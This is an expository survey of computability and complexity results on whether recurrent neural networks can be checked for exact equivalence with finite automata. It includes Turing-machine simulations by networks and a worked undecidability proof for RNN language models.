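# Undecidability and Computational Hardness of Checking Equivalence Between Neural Networks and Finite Automata

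## Networks, automata and the question of exact equivalence

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size vector of numbers, called its hidden state, after each one. A finite automaton also reads a string symbol by symbol, but it has only finitely many states and a fixed table of moves between them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have extracted automata from trained RNNs because a person can follow a small automaton but not a matrix of weights. An extracted automaton is exactly equivalent to the network if both give the same answer on every possible string. Most known results about checking exact equivalence come from computability theory and complexity theory, which study what algorithms can do and how much time and memory they need.

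An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s by switching state at every 1 and staying put at every 0. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained RNNs on the same task. One of their networks had 100 hidden units and was trained on every string of up to 10 symbols, about two thousand in all. To extract an automaton, they recorded the hidden vector after each string in an evaluation set, treated vectors within a small distance ε of each other as one state, and traced which state each symbol led to. The resulting automaton had many redundant states, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the two-state automaton. A network trained on short strings also kept its error near zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

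The paper calls this infinite generalisation, which is a claim about all strings, but the tests cover only a sample. There are 2^10,000 binary strings of length 10,000 alone. The extraction step also has a gap. If two strings lead to exactly the same hidden vector, they get the same answer after every continuation, but if their vectors are a distance ε apart, later updates can drive them further apart.

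Agreement on all short inputs does not prove equivalence either. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied finite-state controllers that do arithmetic by reading and writing on an unbounded grid. Their correct controller for binary addition has 11 states. They also built a 14-state controller that reproduces every step of the correct one on numbers of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer numbers. For multiplication, the correct controller has 32 states, and a faulty one with 38 states matches it only on numbers of up to 5 digits. Most of the networks they trained did not learn these faulty solutions, even when large enough to represent them. This is encouraging about training, but it does not guarantee that any particular network is correct.

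### Recurrent networks as acceptors and as language models

The networks in most of the theorems have a single layer. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, define theirs by a matrix W, a vector v_a for each symbol a, and a starting vector, all with rational entries. On reading a, the hidden state h changes to

h′ = σ(W h + v_a),

where the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. Their σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by 0.

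An RNN serves as an acceptor, a device that answers yes or no to each string, if a threshold is added. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, computes one output number from the last hidden state and accepts the string when that number reaches the threshold. Two hidden units are enough for the even-number task. Write the hidden state as (u, v), start at (0, 0), and let

u′ = ReLU(u + v − x) and v′ = ReLU(x − u − v),

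where x is the symbol just read. The sum u + v is then 0 after an even number of 1s and 1 after an odd number. With 1 − u − v as output and 1/2 as threshold, the network accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. Only three hidden vectors ever occur: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Used as a language model, the same kind of network gives each string a weight. After each symbol, it turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next symbol, including an end marker. It usually does this with the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols and of the end marker. In the simplest example from Chen and colleagues, the alphabet has one letter, a, and all the network's parameters are zero, so "another a" and "end" each have probability 1/2 at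 every step. A string of n letters then has weight 2^−(n+1). The model is consistent because these weights add to 1 over all finite strings. Some RNN language models are inconsistent because they put part of their probability on never stopping.

### Finite automata, with and without weights

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if, beginning in the start state, it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

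A weighted finite automaton (WFA) outputs a number instead. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, defines one with n states by an initial row vector α, an n × n matrix M(a) for each symbol a, and a final column vector η. The weight of the string w = a₁a₂…a_k is

f(w) = α M(a₁) M(a₂) ⋯ M(a_k) η.

A DFA is the special case in which α and each row of each matrix have a single 1, and η marks the accepting states. For the even-number automaton, M(0) is the identity matrix, M(1) swaps the two coordinates, and f(w) is 1 if w has an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

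In a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), the weights are probabilities. The literature has two versions, and Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) use the generative one in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. In this version, the initial weights sum to 1, and each state's stopping weight and the weights of all moves out of it also sum to 1. The weight of a string is the probability of generating exactly that string. A deterministic PFA (PDFA) has at most one move from each state for each symbol. A PDFA with one state, which stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise emits an *a*, assigns every string the same weight as the all-zero network above, and the proof takes one line.

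Bollig uses the older, reactive version, in which the automaton reads a string supplied from outside and moves at random on each symbol. The weight of a string is the probability of ending in an accepting state. In his two-state example, the symbol a leads to the first state with probability 1/3 and to the second with probability 2/3, and b swaps the states. If only the first state accepts, then a followed by k copies of b has weight 1/3 for even k and 2/3 for odd k. Applying a threshold to the weights gives a set of strings called the cut-point language. With a threshold of 1/2, this language contains ab but not a.

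### How to compare two finite automata

The equivalence problem is to decide whether two given machines agree on every string. For two DFAs this is easy. A product automaton runs both on the same input, and each of its states is a pair consisting of one state from each DFA. The two DFAs differ if and only if some reachable pair has one accepting and one rejecting state.

The two-unit network can serve as an example. Its three hidden vectors behave as the states of a DFA: A = (0, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 0), with only A accepting. Comparing this DFA with the two-state automaton produces three reachable pairs of states.

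| Pair | On 0 | On 1 | Do the answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, even | A, even | B, odd | yes, both accept |
| B, odd | C, odd | A, even | yes, both reject |
| C, odd | C, odd | A, even | yes, both reject |

No other pair can occur, so the network and the automaton agree on all strings. If we change one move so that C stays at C on reading 1, the last row leads to the pair (C, even), where one machine rejects and the other accepts. The shortest string that reaches this pair is 101, and the faulty machine is correct on all seven strings of length 2 or less.

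If two deterministic automata with m and n states disagree on some string, the shortest such string has at most mn − 1 symbols, because there are mn pairs of states and a shortest path visits no pair twice. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) gives the best possible limit, m + n − 2. For nondeterministic automata, which may have several next states for one symbol, the limit grows exponentially with the number of states.

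*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) gives the argument for m + n − 2. The states of both machines start in two groups, accepting and rejecting. The first round splits these groups wherever a string of length 1 distinguishes their states, the second round uses strings of length 2, and so on. If a round splits nothing, no later round will, because a longer distinguishing string would still have to distinguish the two states reached after its first symbol. The m + n states start in two groups and can form at most m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split anything. The faulty machine reaches this limit, since 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, the length of 101.

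Van Rossem and Saxe argue that once the learned automaton is finite, training on all strings up to the size of the task's automaton guarantees equivalence. That length is too short for arbitrary automata, since the faulty machine passes every test up to length 2. Their claim also needs their theory that training merges only states with the same future answers. Without it, a learned automaton with n states has to be checked against the task's two-state automaton on all strings up to length n.

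*Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) describes an algorithm by Hopcroft and Karp that checks whether two automata are equivalent without trying every string. The algorithm puts the two start states into one set and keeps merging the sets that contain their successors. It reports a difference when a set holds both an accepting and a rejecting state. For a fixed alphabet, its running time is almost proportional to the number of states.

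Weighted automata have a similar limit. Kiefer shows that if two WFAs with n₁ and n₂ states differ, they differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols. This is because the combined state vectors of the two machines lie in a space of n₁ + n₂ dimensions, which can contain at most that many linearly independent vectors. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) cites a 1971 theorem by Paz that gives the same limit for hidden Markov models, which are closely related to PFAs.

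All these limits depend on the number of states. Bollig describes an RNN as an automaton whose states are its hidden vectors. In exact arithmetic, it may have infinitely many states. On a real computer, the number is finite but enormous. For example, 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each allow up to 2^3200 vectors.

### Undecidable problems

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow. The standard mathematical model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, a machine with finitely many states that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm halts with the correct answer on every input.

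The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts when run on its own text. D would then loop forever if the program halts and stop if it doesn't. Run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

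Other undecidability proofs mostly work by reduction, a translation of one problem into another. Given any program P, write a program Q that reads a string, runs P for as many steps as the string has symbols, and rejects the string if P has stopped by then and accepts it otherwise. Q always finishes, and P never halts exactly when Q agrees with the one-state automaton that accepts every string. An algorithm that could compare arbitrary string-reading programs with that automaton would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. No algorithm can compute a safe test length for such programs either, because testing every string up to that length would settle whether Q agrees with the automaton. Papazov and colleagues prove a result of this second kind for their grid controllers.

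The same holds for RNNs, because a network whose hidden state is computed in exact arithmetic can carry out any computation, and so can take the place of Q.

Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide every case, though single cases may be easy, as the two-unit network was. If an acceptor in exact arithmetic differs from a DFA, trying strings in order of length will eventually find the difference. If they agree, the search runs forever without ruling out a difference on some longer string.

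### The cost of decidable problems

Some restrictions make the equivalence problem decidable, and the remaining question is how much computation it takes to solve. Complexity classes group problems by the computation they need relative to the size of the input (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*).

- P: some algorithm needs a number of steps at most polynomial in the input size.
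- NP: every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP: every "no" answer has such a proof, for instance a short string on which two machines differ.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- EXP: exponential time is enough.
- EXPSPACE: exponential memory is enough.

P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are contained in PSPACE, which is contained in EXP, which is contained in EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An EXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P is known to be a proper subset of EXP. An NP-hard problem has none unless P equals NP.

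Input size depends on notation. The number one million takes 20 digits in binary and a million strokes in unary, which uses one stroke per unit. If an algorithm takes N steps to compare two machines on strings of up to N symbols, it is fast when the input gives N in unary and exponential when the input gives N in binary. Two papers can therefore put the same problem in different complexity classes without contradicting each other. Kiefer and Bollig both write their machines' rational numbers in binary.

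### Equivalence, emptiness and approximation

Three problems recur in research comparing networks with automata. The equivalence problem is to decide whether a network and an automaton give the same answer or weight to every string. The emptiness problem is to decide whether an acceptor accepts any string, which amounts to deciding whether it is equivalent to the one-state automaton that rejects everything. The approximation problem is to determine how far apart two machines are. For language models, Marzouk and de la Higuera measure this distance as the largest difference in weight on any string, and ask whether an algorithm can compute it.

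A guarantee that an extracted automaton agrees with the network on every string depends on whether equivalence between networks and DFAs is decidable. Suppose a procedure took any network of some class and always returned either an equivalent DFA or the correct verdict that none exists. Anyone could then check a network of that class against any DFA by running the procedure and comparing the two automata with the product construction, which takes little computation. So wherever the equivalence problem is undecidable, no such procedure exists, even one that inspects the network's weights.

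## How a recurrent network with exact arithmetic simulates a Turing machine

An RNN has a fixed number of hidden units, so to simulate a Turing machine, whose tape can grow without limit, it must store the tape in the values of those units. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) encodes the tape in the digits of these values. Units that output only 0 or 1 cannot store an unbounded tape, since N of them have at most 2^N joint states and behave as a finite automaton. Jordan Pollack had built a universal network in 1987, but its units multiplied each other's values, and many researchers thought that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag used only weighted sums followed by an activation function, as in an ordinary RNN.

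Their activation function is the saturated linear function:

σ(x) = 0 for x < 0, σ(x) = x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and σ(x) = 1 for x > 1.

All weights and hidden values are rational numbers. The steps below follow the faster construction in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992).

### From a tape to two stacks

A stack is a list that a machine can read and change only at one end, the top. Pushing adds a symbol to the top, and popping removes the top symbol. Cutting a Turing machine's tape at the head gives two stacks.

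Suppose the tape holds 01101 and the head is on the third symbol. The right stack then holds 101, read rightward from the head, and the left stack holds 10, read leftward from the cell beside the head. To move the head one cell to the right, the machine pops the 1 from the right stack and pushes it onto the left one. The right stack now holds 01 and the left holds 110. To overwrite the symbol under the head, the machine pops the old symbol from the right stack and pushes the new one. An empty stack means only blank tape lies in that direction.

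The two-stack machine also has finitely many control states. At each step it reads its state and four bits, which give the top symbol of each stack and whether each stack is empty. It then moves to a new state and, for each stack, pushes 0, pushes 1, pops or leaves the stack unchanged.

### One number for each stack

Let a stack hold the bits b₁b₂…b_n, with b₁ at the top. Its code is the number

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + ⋯ + (2b_n + 1)/4ⁿ,

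and the empty stack has code 0. In base 4, this writes the digit 1 for each 0 in the stack and the digit 3 for each 1. The stack 101 has the code 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

Each stack operation then applies σ once to a linear expression, as Cabessa and Strozecki (2023) describe in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*.

| Operation | Formula | Result for 101, q = 55/64 |
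|---|---|---|
| Read the top | top = σ(4q − 2) | σ(23/16) = 1 |
| Test for emptiness | σ(4q) | σ(55/16) = 1, not empty |
| Push 0 | σ(q/4 + 1/4) | 119/256, the code of 0101 |
| Push 1 | σ(q/4 + 3/4) | 247/256, the code of 1101 |
| Pop | σ(4q − (2 top + 1)) | 7/16, the code of 01 |

Pushing a bit b changes the code q to q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. The division by 4 shifts every digit one place to the right, and the second term fills the first place after the point. Popping multiplies q by 4, which moves the leading digit in front of the point, and then subtracts that digit. The emptiness test works because every non-empty stack has a code of at least 1/4, so 4q is at least 1.

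In the tape example, moving the head right changes the right stack's number from 55/64 to 7/16 and the left stack's number from 13/16, the code of 10, to 61/64, the code of 110.

### Why the code needs gaps

If the top symbol is 0, the code is at least 1/4 and less than 1/2. If the top symbol is 1, the code is at least 3/4 and less than 1. No stack has a code from 1/2 up to 3/4, the interval where 4q − 2 rises from 0 to 1, so the formula for the top gives exactly 0 or 1 for every stack, however long.

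Ordinary binary notation, in which the i-th symbol contributes b_i/2^i, has no such gap. The stack 1000 has the value 1/2, and the value of a 0 followed by 1s approaches 1/2 as the number of 1s grows. The output of a unit with fixed weights changes gradually with its input, so it would be almost the same for 1000 and for a 0 followed by many 1s. No choice of weights would separate the two kinds of stack at every length.

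Some later papers print the code as the sum of b_i/4^i. This version leaves a gap between stacks with different top symbols, but a 0 adds nothing to the sum. The stacks 1 and 10 therefore both get the value 1/4, and a stack of zeros has the same value as an empty stack. A network using this code could not detect where its data ended. The 1 in 2b_i + 1 prevents this by giving every symbol a non-zero digit.

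In base 2, two different stacks can have the same code even if every digit is non-zero. Cabessa and Strozecki also define a code that sums the terms (b_i + 1)/2^i, which gives both 1 and 01 the value 1. In base 4 with non-zero digits, different stacks always have different codes.

### Choosing an operation without multiplication

At every step the network has to carry out exactly one of the four actions on each stack. If it could multiply, it could do this easily by computing all four possible results, multiplying the wanted one by 1 and the others by 0, and adding them up.

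Siegelmann and Sontag get the same effect with a negative term. For a switch r that is 0 or 1 and a number q between 0 and 1,

r · q = σ(q + r − 1).

The right-hand side is σ(q) = q when r is 1 and σ(q − 1) = 0 when r is 0. Suppose the stack holds 101 and the machine wants to push 0. Only the switch for that action is 1, so its unit outputs 119/256. The units for the other three actions receive 55/64 − 1, 247/256 − 1 and 7/16 − 1, which are all negative, so they output 0. The sum is 119/256, which encodes the new stack.

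The switches depend on the control state and the four bits read from the stacks. The logical AND of k bits is σ(l₁ + ⋯ + l_k − k + 1). For a given state, a weighted sum of at most 16 such terms can compute any yes-or-no function of the four bits.

The network needs four updates for one step of the stack machine:

1. It reads the tops and tests for emptiness.
2. It computes the AND terms.
3. It forms the new control state and the four candidate values for each stack.
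4. It adds the candidates.

Four more units count these updates in a cycle. During the first three updates of each cycle, they hold the halting unit at 0, because it could otherwise show a meaningless value.

### Size and speed

A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other machine and an input, and computes what that machine would compute on that input. A network that simulates a universal machine can therefore run any program with one fixed set of weights.

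The universal network of 1991 had fewer than 100,000 units. It used three stacks that could hold only identical marks, and coded s marks as the binary number 0.11…1 with s ones. This simplifies the arithmetic, but such a stack can represent an n-bit string only as a count, which may be as large as 2ⁿ. The network has to change this count one mark at a time, so the simulation is exponentially slower than the Turing machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag later noted.

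The binary stacks of 1992 removed this slowdown. The network simulates a computation of T steps in 4T steps, plus a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. Simulating a two-stack machine with control states numbered 0 to s takes 12s + 50 units. Starting from a small universal machine by Marvin Minsky, Siegelmann and Sontag obtained s = 84, which gives 1,058 units. In the 1995 journal version, they reduced this to 886 units and simulated stack machines in real time, with one network step for each machine step.

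*Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) reduces the number of units to 40, with three network steps for each machine step. The smaller network is slower, because the tiny universal machine it simulates takes on the order of T⁶ steps to reproduce T steps of another machine.

Undecidable questions thus arise even for networks far smaller than those in practical use. Siegelmann and Sontag pointed out that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether a given unit ever reaches the value 1. The question is decidable if every unit outputs only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. They expected it to be decidable for purely linear units too, but did not prove it.

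The languages a recurrent network can recognise also depend on the kind of number used for its weights. Siegelmann (1993), in *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that networks with integer weights recognise only the regular languages, the languages that finite automata recognise. Networks with rational weights can recognise every language that a Turing machine can decide, and networks with real weights can recognise every language. A single real weight can hold an infinite table of answers in its digits, including answers that no algorithm could compute. The undecidability proofs for equivalence use only rational weights, which a person can write down and give to an algorithm.

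### ReLU units and the halting neuron

Many networks use the ReLU, which does not level off at 1. Chen and colleagues translate the construction with the identity

σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

For x = 23/16, the two terms are 23/16 and 7/16, and their difference is 1.

Each saturated linear unit n becomes two ReLU units, n₁ and n₂. Both receive the same weighted sum as n, but n₂'s bias is lower by 1. Wherever a unit used n with weight u, it now uses n₁ with weight u and n₂ with weight −u. The difference n₁ − n₂ equals the original value of n at every step. The number of units doubles, so the 886-unit network becomes a ReLU network with 1,772 units.

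The later proofs do not need a universal network. They start from one Turing machine M, running on an empty tape, and build a network for that machine alone. One unit of the network, the halting neuron, reports whether M has stopped. Chen and colleagues use it in the following form. For every deterministic Turing machine M there is an RNN with saturated linear units and a one-letter input alphabet in which

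- the halting neuron is 0 at every step if M never halts;
- the halting neuron is 1 at step T, and 0 at every other step, if M halts after T steps.

In the ReLU version, the difference between two units serves this purpose. The input letter carries no information, and each further letter only lets the network make one more update.

### Smooth sigmoid units

The construction relies on the flat parts of σ, which turn values slightly below 0 into exactly 0 and values slightly above 1 into exactly 1, so the control bits never drift. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve common in practice, has no flat parts. Even when its inputs are exactly 0 or 1, a sigmoid unit cannot compute their AND exactly, because its output differs slightly between the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1). These small errors then reach the numbers that store the data.

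Kilian and Siegelmann (1993) proved in *On the power of sigmoid neural networks* that sigmoid networks are universal. They designed an alarm clock machine, which stores data in the timing of a set of clocks. A clock stores the number n by going off n steps after a reference clock, and delaying it by one step adds 1. The control part is inactive between alarms and keeps no state from one active period to the next. While it is inactive, its units settle into a steady state, so they disturb the stored data less than they would if they had to hold a control state. The network replaces the clocks with counters, which are units that count up and down. A counter with value v outputs a number close to B^−v, for a constant B greater than 2.

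The journal version, Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, states the result in terms of a single unit, whose value exceeds 3/4 at some time if the simulated machine halts and is at most 1/4 at all other times. These thresholds replace the halting neuron's exact values of 0 and 1.

This result is weaker in practice than the one for saturated linear units. Simulating T steps of a Turing machine can take the network a number of steps exponential in T, and even the slightest noise or rounding can make the simulation fail. Some of the weights are solutions of a transcendental equation, so the proof does not cover sigmoid networks with only rational weights. Kilian and Siegelmann conjectured that rational weights are enough.

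### Computing after the last symbol

In the 1992 construction, the network pushes each input bit onto a stack as it arrives. A second input line indicates when the string has ended. The network can then compute for any number of steps, and a dedicated output unit signals when the answer is ready. *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues, 1993) uses the same convention, in which the network receives each symbol for only one step but may keep computing after the last one.

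The acceptors and language models that researchers compare with automata usually must produce a result as soon as the string ends, so they make about n updates on a string of n symbols. With rational weights and ReLU or saturated linear units, each update adds at most a fixed number of bits to the hidden numbers, so a computer can reproduce the result for any one string in polynomial time. Such an acceptor therefore cannot decide every language that a Turing machine can.

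The equivalence problem is still undecidable under this restriction, because strings can be arbitrarily long. Like the program Q in the reduction from the halting problem, the network simulates more steps of a machine on longer strings.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, object that RNNs are universal only with infinite precision and unbounded computation time. Both assumptions affect what a network can compute from a given string, but only infinite precision is essential for the equivalence problem.

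### How many bits the stacks need

In binary, the code of 101 is 0.110111. Each 1 in the stack appears as 11 and each 0 as 01, so a stack of n symbols takes 2n binary places. The last place always holds a 1, so all 2n places are needed. A hidden number with 32 places after the point can hold 16 symbols, and pushing a 17th would shift the bottom symbol past the last place and lose it.

A more efficient code could save at most half of these bits, because there are 2ⁿ stacks of n bits and distinguishing them takes at least n bits. A network with a fixed number of units and a fixed number of bits per unit can therefore store only a limited amount of tape.

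Balcázar and colleagues proved that a Turing machine can accept a language with a number of tape cells proportional to S(n) if and only if a network can accept it with numbers whose length in bits is proportional to S(n). Here S(n) is any memory limit that is at least as large as the input length n and that a machine can compute within that limit.

Every hidden number has finitely many digits at any given moment, but there is no limit on how many. Cabessa and Strozecki cite a lemma that a number of bits proportional to the running time is always enough to give the right output. A real computer with enough memory could therefore run any halting computation, using software for arbitrary-precision arithmetic. But no fixed number of bits is enough for all computations, and in general no algorithm can work out beforehand how many a given computation will need. Such an algorithm would solve the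 halting problem, because a machine with a known memory limit either halts or repeats an earlier configuration. With a fixed number of bits, the equivalence problem becomes decidable, though solving it often takes a great deal of computation.

### Memory outside the network

Chung and Siegelmann list three possible sources of unlimited memory for a network: numbers of unlimited length, an unlimited number of units, and a separate memory that grows as needed. Their main construction uses the third, with 54 units of fixed precision and two external stacks, one for each half of the tape.

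This network keeps the symbols nearest to the head in ordinary hidden units, up to a fixed limit of p for each half of the tape. When this space is full, the network pushes the stored number onto an external stack as one block. When the space is empty, the network pops the top block back. With p = 3 and eight symbols in one half of the tape, two symbols are in the network and the other six are on the stack in two blocks. Blocks further down do not change until the head comes near them, so each machine step takes three network steps, however long the tape is. Ordinary gradient training does not apply directly to these stacks because pushing and popping whole blocks is not differentiable.

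Language models that call external tools raise a similar question. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a recurrent model with B bits of internal state as a finite automaton with at most 2^B states, which sends commands to a tool and receives observations from it. If the tool has a finite number of states m, a product automaton can run the model and the tool together, so the combination is still a finite automaton and the tool adds about log₂ m bits of memory.

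This holds only if the tool also processes its input and commands as a finite automaton would. Otherwise, even a tool with a single bit of memory could set that bit by a rule that no algorithm can compute, and the model could read the result.

For every Turing machine, Zubić and colleagues construct a finite controller that simulates it using a tape of unlimited length. The controller only needs commands to read a cell, write to it and move left or right. The number of bits it needs grows only logarithmically with the machine's number of states and tape symbols. They also show that testing whether two strings of n bits are equal takes at least 2ⁿ controller states without the tape or any other tool, while a single controller of constant size can do it for every n with the tape.

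An automaton extracted from such a model's hidden states can describe how the model chooses its next command, but not what is on the tape. A guarantee about the whole system's answers would also have to cover the tape, and if the tape is unlimited, the halting problem applies again even though every number inside the network has fixed precision.

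## Why no algorithm can check a recurrent network against even a one-state automaton

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary RNN language model with ReLU units and an arbitrary PDFA give every string the same weight. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved this by reduction from the halting problem. Their proof uses a single one-state PDFA, which at every step stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise emits an a. It gives aⁿ, the string of n a's, the weight 1/2^(n+1).

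### From a Turing machine to a language model

For any Turing machine M and input w, Marzouk and de la Higuera build a ReLU network that simulates M on w, with w encoded in the initial hidden vector. Each letter a that the network reads advances the simulation by one update, and a halting neuron switches from 0 to 1 when M halts.

To make this simulator a language model, they give it a score for each possible next symbol. The score for a is the value h of the halting neuron, and the score for the end marker is always 0. A softmax with base 2 turns these scores into probabilities:

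P(a) = 2^h / (2^h + 1) and P(end) = 1 / (2^h + 1).

While h is 0, both probabilities are 1/2, exactly as in the automaton. When h is 1, they are 2/3 and 1/3.

If M never halts on w, the network gives every string aⁿ the weight (1/2)ⁿ · 1/2, the same weight as the automaton. If M halts, let T be the network step at which the halting neuron becomes 1. The network then gives a^T the weight (1/2)^T · 1/3, while the automaton gives it (1/2)^T · 1/2. The two are therefore equivalent if and only if M never halts on w. An algorithm for the equivalence problem would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

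Building the network doesn't require running M, and writing down its weights takes time polynomial in the sizes of M and w. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes software that does this kind of translation. It sets every weight of a Siegelmann–Sontag network from a Turing machine's transition function and terminal states, without training.

Two details of the proof are easy to adjust. Marzouk and de la Higuera use one halting neuron, but in a ReLU network the halting signal is the difference between two units. The score for a is then the first unit's value minus the second's, which is still a weighted sum. They also chose base 2 to avoid technical complications. With the usual base e, the probability of a at step T is e/(e + 1), about 0.73, instead of 2/3, and the argument still works.

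Chen and colleagues had already used the same method to prove that no algorithm can decide whether two ReLU language models are equivalent. They compared the simulating network with a trivial network that gives aⁿ the weight 1/2^(n+1). Marzouk and de la Higuera replaced that trivial network with an automaton.

### A machine that halts at step 3

Suppose the halting neuron has the value 1 at step 3 and 0 at every other step. The two models then give these weights:

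| String | Network | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a | 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| aa | 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8 | 1/8 |
| aaa | 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/24 | 1/16 |
| aaaa | 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/24 | 1/32 |

The network gives aaa less weight than the automaton does because it is less likely to stop there. Every longer string gets 4/3 of the automaton's weight. The network's weights still add up to 1: 7/8 for the first three strings, 1/24 for aaa and 1/12 for all longer strings together.

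Every network in the proof stops with probability at least 1/3 at each step. The probability of generating more than n letters therefore shrinks to 0 as n grows, so each network is a consistent language model. This means that restricting the equivalence problem to consistent language models does not make it decidable.

The network in the table is equivalent to a PDFA with five states, though not to the one-state automaton. The first three states stop with probability 1/2, the fourth stops with probability 1/3, and the fifth stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to itself. The same pattern takes T + 2 states if M halts at step T, and one state is enough if M never halts. The problem is therefore undecidable even though every network in this family is equivalent to some finite automaton.

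The same argument shows that no algorithm can extract an equivalent PDFA from a network, even if it only has to work on networks that have one. Comparing the extracted PDFA with the one-state automaton is easy and would show whether M halts. Nor can any algorithm use the network's weights to compute an upper limit on the number of states the PDFA needs, because running M for that many steps would also show whether it halts.

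In a related result, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a given network is equivalent to one with at most n hidden units, even for n = 0. A network with no hidden units makes the same prediction at every step, so it behaves like a one-state automaton.

### Which parts of the problem matter

The theorem extends to PFAs and WFAs. Every PDFA is a PFA, and every PFA is a WFA, so an algorithm that compared networks with either kind could also compare them with the one-state automaton.

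The problem remains undecidable even when the network's weights are fixed, because a universal network can run any program given the right initial hidden vector. For one ReLU network with fewer than 2,000 units, no algorithm can decide, for every rational initial hidden vector, whether the network is equivalent to the one-state automaton.

The simulation, and hence the proof, depends on the ReLU activation function's bend at 0. Marzouk and de la Higuera suggest that the simulation works for any computable function that is linear between 0 and 1. This is too broad, because it includes the identity function, which leaves every number unchanged. With the identity as its activation function, a one-letter network with N hidden units is a linear system. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, its two scores are equal at every step if they are equal at the first N + 1 steps. An algorithm can therefore compare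 the network with the one-state automaton by checking N + 1 predictions.

### Why no exact distance is computable

A distance between two language models is normally 0 if they are equivalent and positive otherwise. An algorithm that computed such a distance exactly for every ReLU network and every PDFA would therefore decide equivalence. Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that no such distance is computable. Their argument relies only on the distance being 0 exactly when the models are equivalent, so it also applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how one probability distribution differs from another that is not strictly a distance because it is not symmetric.

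The distance between a network and an automaton can be defined as the largest difference between the weights they give to any one string. In the family of networks from the proof, this distance is 2^−T/6 if M halts at step T, and 0 if M never halts. For T = 3 it is 1/16 − 1/24 = 1/48. Simulating M for 17 steps is enough to find the distance to within one millionth, because if M halts later, the distance is less than one millionth. But no number of steps is enough to show that the distance is exactly 0. Computing the distance up to a tolerance is a separate problem from checking equivalence, and an algorithm can solve it for some classes of models.

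The example also shows how much the measured error depends on the choice of distance. If M halts after a million steps, the network and the automaton give every string weights that differ by less than 2^−1,000,000. But after exactly a million letters, the probability of stopping is 1/3 in the network and 1/2 in the automaton. Under a measure based on single predictions, this difference would be a large error.

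### Finding a difference and ruling one out

Trying strings in order of length finds any difference in weight between a network and an automaton, just as it does for acceptors. This works even with the irrational weights that the ordinary softmax produces, because the search can return to each string repeatedly and compute its weights to more digits each time. If the two weights differ, the difference will eventually exceed the possible rounding error.

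Any procedure that never wrongly answers "equivalent" must fail to confirm some pairs of networks and automata that are equivalent. Suppose one confirmed them all, though it might run forever on pairs that differ. We could run it alongside the search for a difference, which halts whenever the network and the automaton disagree on some string. One of the two would always halt with the right answer, so together they would decide equivalence, which no algorithm can do.

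No computable function of the network's size gives a string length at which testing can safely stop. For example, one Turing machine with only five states and two tape symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps on an empty tape before it halts. A network that simulates it at one update per machine step agrees with the one-state automaton on every string of up to 47,176,869 letters and gives the next string the wrong weight.

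### A single network

Whether a particular network and automaton are equivalent is still decidable, because the answer is either "yes" or "no" and one of two trivial programs prints it. But no algorithm can determine, for every network, which program is correct.

For many networks, a proof can settle whether the network is equivalent to the one-state automaton. For example, if M only moves its head to the right and stays in the same state, it never halts. A short proof by induction then shows that the halting neuron stays at 0, so the network is equivalent to the automaton. The theorem does not show how often training produces a hard case, since its networks are constructed rather than trained on data.

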